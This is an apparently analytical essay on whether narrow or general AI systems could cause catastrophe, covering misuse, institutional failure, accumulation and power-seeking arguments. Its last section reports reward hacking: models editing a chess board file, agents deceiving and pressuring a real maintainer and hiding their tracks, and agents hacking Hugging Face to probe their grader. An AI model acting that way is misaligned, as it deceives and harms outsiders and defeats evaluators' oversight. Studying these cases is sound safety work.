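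A planner like this has no information about what a molecule is for, so its objective does not protect against misuse. Most of the protection comes from the work that remains after the planning. An attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, which the *International AI Safety Report* notes some experts consider serious obstacles for novices. AI-generated biological designs also often fail, so someone has to test them in a laboratory. Even a finished weapon may fall far short of a catastrophe. The person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, but the attack killed five people (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

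The argument that people could cause a catastrophe with narrow systems is weakest on this practical work, and the AI that seems most likely to help with it is general. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a general language model, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. General agents can also operate specialised biological tools for users who don't know how. Narrow tools by themselves are probably more useful to a state weapons programme, which already has skilled staff and laboratories, than to a lone novice.

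### Failure inside institutions

Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm. An institution can also do harm by accident if it gives a narrow program too much influence, as happened in the US stock market on 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account by two US market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If traders had exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next would have been about 9,000.

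Volume usually gives some idea of how much a market can absorb, but it can mislead in a panic because traders who quickly pass the same contracts to one another increase the volume without taking any off the market. A program with this rule may therefore sell faster just as real buyers are disappearing. This one sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By the end, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

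The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied, and by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the selling began, it had almost recovered. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities had taken place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Chin puts the temporary loss in market value at almost $1 trillion.

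None of the programs needed to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, behaved much as they had on the three previous days. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program was to blame. One data company argued that the program never placed orders designed to execute immediately, but a later study found that about half of its orders were.

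The selling program was far simpler than AlphaZero. It followed a fixed rule and didn't search, but its orders went to one of the most important markets in the world. The damage was well below the threshold for catastrophe, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall. Regulators and exchanges soon tried out further "circuit breakers", which halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes, as the Associated Press reported in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*.

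A nuclear exchange has no such reset. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) describes how, in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov knew something about how countries fight wars, which the system's model of its sensor signals did not include.

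A warning system can be very reliable and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm. Suppose it never misses an attack and gives a false alarm once every ten years. If real attacks happen once in a thousand years, it will give about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Officers therefore have to combine the alarm with other knowledge, such as whether there is a political crisis, and they need time to do so.

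Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that warning systems are already partly automated and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems. AI in nuclear command is thought to be limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News International's (2026) account of the latest yearbook from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The immediate concern is therefore more that a program will mislead or hurry the people who can launch missiles than that it will launch them itself.

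AI could help cause a nuclear war even if armies kept it out of nuclear systems altogether. SIPRI (2025) points out that AI in conventional forces could shorten the time available to detect and respond to threats, and that pressure to react faster increases the risk of a miscalculation that leads to nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. They are writing about current AI in general, but a narrow program could have any of these effects.

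The nuclear case is the most convincing example of how a narrow system could help cause a catastrophe, because the weapons already exist and one bad decision could be enough. But AI might also make such a decision less likely. A better detector would have recognised the sunlight in 1983, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, and they returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). Whether AI increases the danger overall depends largely on whether governments use the time it saves to check the information or to act sooner.

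### Accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, none of which has to be catastrophic by itself, gradually weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock it would once have survived. Her examples of these disruptions include manipulation, poor computer security, surveillance and economic instability.

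A simple calculation shows how damage of this kind could add up. Suppose a country can survive a major cyberattack as long as at least one of five safeguards works, such as backup power, a functioning government or public trust in official advice. If each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five fail in one attack out of 100,000. If each chance rises to 30%, all five fail in about one attack out of 400. Tripling each safeguard's chance of failure therefore makes collapse 243 times as likely. If one cause weakens several safeguards at once, they will tend to fail together, which raises the risk further.

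Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a different kind of accumulation in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In outline, his story goes like this:

1. Companies automate more and more of their management, because those that do so outcompete the rest.
2. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, since they can all work at the same speed.
3. Their dealings become too fast and complicated for directors and regulators to follow, although each company appears to be doing well.
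4. The companies together use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

If a government closes one of the companies in this story, its competitors take its business and the process continues. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it doesn't depend on any particular participant. The economy as a whole shows the persistence that Soares expects from a single capable agent, though no company plans to take over. The companies don't need to conspire either, unlike the colluding narrow agents that worry Bengio and colleagues.

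Critch's story, though, involves broadly competent systems, because software that can run a company has to negotiate, plan and deal with the law. Chin's account of gradual loss of control likewise begins with "AIs with general capabilities" that replace human workers. It is hard to see how route planners and chess programs could together take over an economy. Narrow systems fit Kasirzadeh's version better, since a program doesn't need to be general to recommend inflammatory videos, recognise faces in a crowd or trade shares.

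There is little direct evidence for either version. Chin uses the flash crash as a precedent because automated trading took years to spread and the collapse took minutes. But the market also recovered in minutes, and the authorities then improved its safeguards. Chin also mentions a slower case when discussing environmental risk. Chemicals from refrigerators, an ordinary product, seriously damaged the ozone layer, though no user intended it. Scientists warned about the damage in 1974, and governments did agree on a treaty, but not until 1987.

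For accumulated harm to end in catastrophe, AI would have to do damage faster than institutions can repair it, or damage those institutions themselves. This is possible but hard to test, because the early signs would be things like falling trust and more frequent cyberattacks, which have many other causes and don't usually lead to collapse.

### Narrow search that speeds up AI

DeepMind has used AlphaZero's method to improve the basic routines that computers run. This might speed the development of dangerous general systems, even though the programs that found the improvements work only on their own narrow problems.

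AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in October 2022, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. Applying his method twice reduces the number of multiplications for two 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49.

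DeepMind turned the search for such shortcuts into a one-player game in which each move is one multiplication and the aim is to finish the calculation in as few moves as possible. Its system, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. When DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular chips, it found ways to multiply large matrices 10–20% faster than the standard methods.

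AlphaDev followed in June 2023. It builds short programs one machine instruction at a time, and DeepMind rewarded it for programs that were correct and fast. Its routines sorted five-item lists up to 70% faster than existing ones, and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster. Developers added the routines to a widely used library for the programming language C++, so computers around the world now run them constantly.

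These are impressive results on problems that experts had studied for decades, but they have little effect on the speed of AI development. Suppose that matrix multiplication takes up 80% of a model's training time, and that a new method makes it 15% faster. Total training time falls by about 10%. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that general improvements in algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a one-time saving of 10% equals about five weeks of normal progress. Faster sorting matters even less, because training a neural network involves very little sorting.

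A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, shows that a large speedup in one routine can save little time on the whole job. In 2025 it made an important part of the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve relies on language models to propose changes to programs, so it isn't narrow in the way AlphaZero is.

Narrow search has therefore contributed to AI development, but only a little. Even if it contributed a lot, the danger would still come from the general systems it helped people build. Narrow research can affect when a catastrophe would happen, but this gives no reason to think one could happen without a general system.

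### Who supplies the general competence

A defender of the central position can reply that in all these cases the tool does part of the job and people or institutions do the rest.

| Case | What the tool supplies | What people and institutions supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological attack | Designs, and perhaps a plan for making them | Intent, materials, laboratory work and release |
| Flash crash | Sales at a fixed share of volume | Money, access to the market and other trading programs |
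| Nuclear warning | An alarm or a recommendation | Weapons, procedures and the decision to launch |
| Accumulation | Many separate services and decisions | Dependence on the tools and competition to use them |
| Faster AI development | Quicker routines | Nearly all the research and the computing power |

This reply is correct about machines acting alone. None of the narrow tools could get its own materials, persuade anybody to help or respond to an attempt to stop it. When the futures exchange paused trading, the selling program didn't look for another exchange. The misuse or failure of a narrow tool therefore doesn't support the idea that AlphaZero might one day escape its operators.

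The reply is much weaker as an argument about total risk. Many people could misuse a narrow tool, so it can raise the total a great deal without any machine becoming general. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year. The total risk is about 0.1% a year. If a narrow tool makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to about 1%. People still supply nearly all the competence, but removing the tool would remove nine-tenths of the risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real effect of design tools, which also help defenders detect diseases and develop vaccines.

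Carlsmith worries less about systems that don't seek power because they don't resist correction, but this reasoning also fails to cover deliberate misuse. The person using a design tool may resist correction even though the tool won't. If a supplier refuses an order, a determined attacker can try another supplier, lie about the purpose or recruit somebody with a licence. Together, a person and a narrow tool form a general, goal-directed system. A catastrophe in this case still needs general, goal-directed competence, but a human can supply it.

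Accidents in institutions don't fit this pattern, because nobody is trying to cause the harm. A false nuclear alarm could lead to a war that everyone involved wanted to avoid. They have general competence, but they may have only minutes to use it, or may trust the program too much to question it.

The measures that would help also differ from those for a rogue agent, because none of them requires giving a machine better goals. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, developers can restrict access to the most dangerous tools, and governments can give their leaders more time to decide.

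But the division of labour in the table is already changing. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that general agents can now operate specialised biological tools and laboratory equipment. If such agents can do more of the remaining work, a human attacker will have to do less, and an agent with its own reasons to cause harm could eventually use the same tools without a human attacker.

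## The claim that general capability is the wrong thing to fear

If narrow tools can contribute to a catastrophe, generality may be a poor way to tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Some critics go further and doubt that "general intelligence" has a definite meaning. Others would rather monitor how much power people give a system, whether it has a few particular skills, or what goals it would use power to pursue.

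### Intelligence without a scale

Warnings about superintelligence often rely on ranking intelligence along a single line, with mice near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then people, and machines climbing past them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes this line as placing a chess program below people, even though it beats them at chess, because people can do a much wider range of things. An old objection is that no such line exists. Calculators, bats and people are good at different things, and combining their skills into one number requires deciding how much each skill counts. On this view, "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and so is a warning about machines that are smarter than humans.

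Russell largely agrees that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. His example is a chess program that plans very well but remembers nothing. He still thinks general capability is something to fear, and he compares people with chimpanzees to show why. Some chimpanzees beat people at recalling numbers flashed briefly on a screen, so the two species don't fit on a single scale either. Yet chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what people do with their forests, because people are far ahead in enough of the skills that matter.

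Some comparisons don't need a scale. Suppose a person scores 5, 6 and 4 for planning, persuasion and engineering. A machine that scores 9, 8 and 9 is ahead however we weight the three skills, but one that scores 9, 2 and 9 may be ahead or behind, depending on how much persuasion counts.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, makes the point in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, with a spoof paper claiming to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is larger by all three measures. The group adds that it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

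This answer works well for machines that are far ahead of people at everything relevant, but less well for current agents, which are much better at some tasks than others. A list of what a current agent can and can't do is more informative than a rank, and calling an agent "general" is shorthand for a long list of abilities.

### Power that people grant

Common definitions of intelligence also conflate it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's measure mostly avoids this problem because it tests every agent in the same environments, so it would give Stalin no credit for having an army, even though his army is why people had reason to fear him.

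Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously without escaping human control. They consider the usual descriptions of superintelligence incoherent and focus on power, the ability to modify one's environment. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that power belongs to the system and its environment together, and "that environment is something that we control".

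This view places the danger in one of a planner's four parts, the action space, and especially in what people connect it to. A program that invents brilliant trading strategies has no power over a market until somebody gives it an account, and the size of the account limits the damage it can do. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a drug-discovery program doubled its own abilities, its drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

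AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess in hours, but Narayanan and Kapoor think games are unusual, partly because mistakes in a game do no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop similar to AlphaZero's, in which better driving allowed more realistic testing, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

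Chess also rewards computation to an unusual degree. In many real tasks, much of the error comes from chance. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election a month beforehand, even a perfect forecaster has a 30% chance of naming the wrong winner, and more computing power won't help. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

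The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually good forecasters, and again when they learned to combine their judgements. Before each advance, a critic could have called the existing standard the limit. The group also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the car companies may have taken two decades because their programs learned inefficiently.

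The dispute about power depends partly on how freely people give it to AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace even if some hospitals are cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys often count mundane uses like transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the average doctor, but caution on average does little to reduce the risk if one careless company or army can cause a disaster.

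A more basic reply is that a system can gain power that nobody granted it. Someone with no money or allies can acquire both by being clever and persuasive, and a program that is good enough at hacking can give itself access its owners withheld. The AI Futures Project compares the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as auditing and monitoring, to ordinary computer security. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but not a national intelligence service that has decided to read your email.

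Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a middle position. They reject the idea that more capable AI simply means greater danger, and list other conditions for a catastrophe that an AI system causes by itself, including autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards. They also think that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But these conditions are not independent of capability. If a capable enough system can gain access for itself, restricting its access gives an operator less control than it seems to.

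In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They became less confident after hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they described control as an unsolved problem. They argued that known methods would have prevented the incident, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

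The second admission is significant because the original argument was that risks materialise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to step in. The OpenAI agents did their damage before anyone had decided to deploy them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the company had still chosen the agents' environment, and had chosen badly. They also count the incidents as support for their expectation of gradual change, since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

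### A few dangerous skills

Kapoor and Narayanan object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, as if its existence led to an endless list of dangers. They would instead identify particular risks and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks urgent, because agents can carry them out without help, and also mention biological weapons and military AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arrives at a similar list from nearly the opposite starting point. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They take superintelligence very seriously, and compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology rather than to electricity. But they find general intelligence too vague a category to plan around, and prefer to watch a few specific capabilities with very high stakes.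 They worry mainly about AI that helps terrorists make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, AI that upsets the military balance between states, and AI that escapes human control, perhaps after automating AI research.

A regulator who followed this advice would stop asking whether a system is narrow or general, because either kind might supply most of the capabilities. The examples in the table are partly hypothetical.

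| Capability | A narrow route | A general route |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pathogen | A biological design tool | A language model that guides laboratory work |
| Attacking infrastructure | A program that only finds software flaws | An agent that finds a flaw, breaks in and adapts to the defenders |
| Finding nuclear submarines | A program that only analyses sensor data | An agent that designs better sensors |
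| Speeding up AI research | A search for faster basic routines | Agents that plan and run experiments |

Countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate even if an enemy destroys everything on land. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and remove this assurance, which could tempt one side to strike first or the other to fire before it loses its missiles. A program that located the submarines could be as narrow as AlphaZero, with a model of underwater noise as its basis and coordinates as its output. A broad model that can write good poetry and give adequate legal advice might have none of the capabilities on the list.

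A list is also easier to act on than a definition of general intelligence. Developers can test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, and they can restrict that ability without settling what intelligence is.

A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, expect some weapons that nobody can foresee today. Skills can also combine. Carlsmith's hacker would score low on a biology test but could still hire a biologist. And because developers train general models on nearly everything, one new model may cross several thresholds at once, including some that nobody was measuring. So generality is still a useful warning sign, even for someone who cares only about the listed dangers.

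### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, leaves capability aside and asks why a capable system would want to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument needs a premise that some badly aligned systems will seek power over people, and its defenders usually support this by instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks they slide between three claims:

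- Goal Realization: power would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

He argues against the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent has several goals, and the fact that power would help with one of them doesn't show that the agent would sacrifice the rest to get it.

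Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment is not enough to support the argument for catastrophic risk. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument needs an agent that hardly minds disempowering people, or one whose other goals can outweigh its objection to doing so. For example, an agent that values human disempowerment at minus a million and each chess win at one would take over the world to gain a million and one extra wins.

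Thorstad grants that goals this bad are easy to produce if programmers have to write them as simple formulas, but he doubts that they are likely in systems that understand language. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

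He also raises three objections to using a theorem by Turner and colleagues to support the catastrophic claim. The theorem concerns how many ways of reshuffling rewards favour keeping options open.

The theorem mainly supports a conclusion about shutdown. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, resisting shutdown makes it more dangerous, but that doesn't explain why it was trying to disempower humanity.

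The result also depends on how an engineer defines the options. In the example of an agent choosing where to settle, with one shutdown state and a thousand others, shutdown is best in one case out of 1,001. An engineer could replace shutdown with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a closed region of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland has 9,000 states, it contains the best one in 90% of cases, so most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. This would be an easy safety measure if it worked. If it wouldn't work on a sophisticated agent, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want.

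Finally, reshuffled values may not be ones the agent could easily have had. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Of the 24 ways to rank these options, 18 put a crime first. It doesn't follow that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't produce a ranking at random. Training doesn't produce an agent's values at random either.

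These objections to the theorem apply to narrow and general systems alike, because its mathematics is the same for both. The argument about language applies only to general systems, and it reverses the usual ranking of the two. Thorstad expects a program with a simple hand-written objective to have badly wrong goals, while broad training teaches a system that people don't want tumours. AlphaZero is still safe, because it has no means of gaining power over anybody. On his account, the system to worry about would combine a crude objective with a broad model of the world, as AIXI does.

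One good reply from defenders is that GPT-4o's answer shows what it knows about human values, which may differ from what it would do. Demski noticed the same good sense in GPT-4 and feared that training for reward would erode it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Their conduct is evidence against relying on moral knowledge to prevent bad behavior, but it falls far short of showing that they would disempower humanity.

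The other objection is that Thorstad demands more than the argument for AI risk needs. Carlsmith's premise is that some systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what a wide range of agents would probably do. If each of 200 independently trained systems had a 1% chance of catastrophic goals, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had them. That system would still have to defeat people and the other 199, so the risk of catastrophe would be much lower. But Thorstad's argument works better against the claim that takeover is the default than against the claim that it is a serious possibility.

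### Observations that would count against each doubt

The objection about scales would matter much less in practice if one system outperformed expert teams at every skill a takeover requires, from hacking to running factories, because nobody would then need to weigh one skill against another.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively. Programs that clearly outperformed the best human teams at forecasting or persuasion would refute one of their specific predictions. An agent that obtained money and computers nobody had given it, and kept them for months against competent defenders, would be stronger evidence against the thesis, because it would show that people no longer controlled the environment. A very harmful incident with no smaller ones before it would also be stronger evidence.

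A system would provide strong evidence against the approach based on specific capabilities if it passed every test on the list and then caused, or nearly caused, a disaster through an untested ability or a combination of individually harmless ones.

Thorstad's doubt is about motives, so a single hack is weak evidence either way. The evidence against him would be strong if, in realistic tests, broadly trained agents from several developers repeatedly accepted severe harm to people for small gains on their tasks, even though they could all explain what people value, and if more capable agents did so more often.

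## How narrow and general systems behave when their goals are badly specified

If a system's danger depends on what it can affect, a mistake in its goal should do little damage when the system can act only within a game, and more when it can act outside one. Researchers have recorded such mistakes since at least the 1990s, first in evolved programs and game-playing agents and more recently in agents with internet access.

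A goal can go wrong in at least two ways. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. AI companies usually call this reward hacking or cheating. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

### Faults in game programs

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored about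 20% higher on average than human players.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that finishing a race takes three minutes and earns 3,000 points, while circling earns 20 points a second, or 3,600 points in the same time. A more capable agent would not have fixed this, because it would only have found a faster way to circle.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. Once the agent was good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the monsters but tended to run past the coin to the end of the level.

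The reward was specified correctly, but getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level. Training therefore could not distinguish the two goals, much as Cohen's agent cannot tell at first whether its reward depends on the box or the camera. When the researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels, the agent ignored it less often.

The third case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses MCTS and is built along the same lines as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary did not play Go well in general, but it learned to let KataGo surround some of its stones and then to surround the ring of stones KataGo had formed. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

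The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the adversary still won 72%. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the adversary's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help.

KataGo's goal was correctly specified throughout. Its error was in its learned judgement of positions, and a longer search corrected only part of it. An earlier adversary came closer to specification gaming by exploiting the strict scoring rules that computers use. KataGo passed when a human would have considered the game won, but lost under those rules.

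The worst results in these cases were a burning virtual boat, a missed coin and some lost games. The boat-racing agent was harmless largely because it steered a boat in a video game rather than a real one.

### Chess with access to the computer

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran an experiment that gave general systems the goal of a game program. It told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, in an environment where they could also change files on the computer. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. One of its approaches was to edit the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

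AlphaZero would simply have lost to an opponent it could not beat. The experiment therefore gives some support to the earlier thought experiment about training two systems never to lose at chess. Ordinary chess training may not reward tricks, as one objection held, but these models presumably learned them in other training. The damage in this case was limited to the test computer.

### The UK AISI test

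In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the cybersecurity challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

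UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the challenge. It then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

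The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This only partly explains the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the exercise. It had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation:

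1. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the agent continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.
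4. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person and whether it was within the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

This supports the reply to Thorstad that a model may know what people value without acting on it. Like GPT-4o, Mythos 5 answered sensibly when asked, but it then attacked. Most of the other models in the replays showed the same gap between answers and actions to some degree, though for several it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

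The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. Every bad reason they found supported carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because they had no access to the details of that training.

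The researchers built 100 other simulated challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
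| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because the attack seemed impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Anthropic's newer models refrained mainly because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. The high figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it said that the results of its actions were fabricated.

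### The Hugging Face breach

The same month, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no known solution. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

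Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. But some had learned from ExploitGym's published paper and code that its scorer also checked whether an agent had found the answer in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Either way, they gained nothing, because the scorer OpenAI was using did not make this second check. The boat-racing agent, by contrast, did earn points by circling.

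OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the boat-racing agent as an early example of the same fault. It also describes how the fault grew during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents increasingly looked for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face shut them out two days after the break-in of 11 July, without knowing where they had come from. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, although in late May one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and the internet.

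Some agents saw the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another recognised that it had no permission to attack and paused, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

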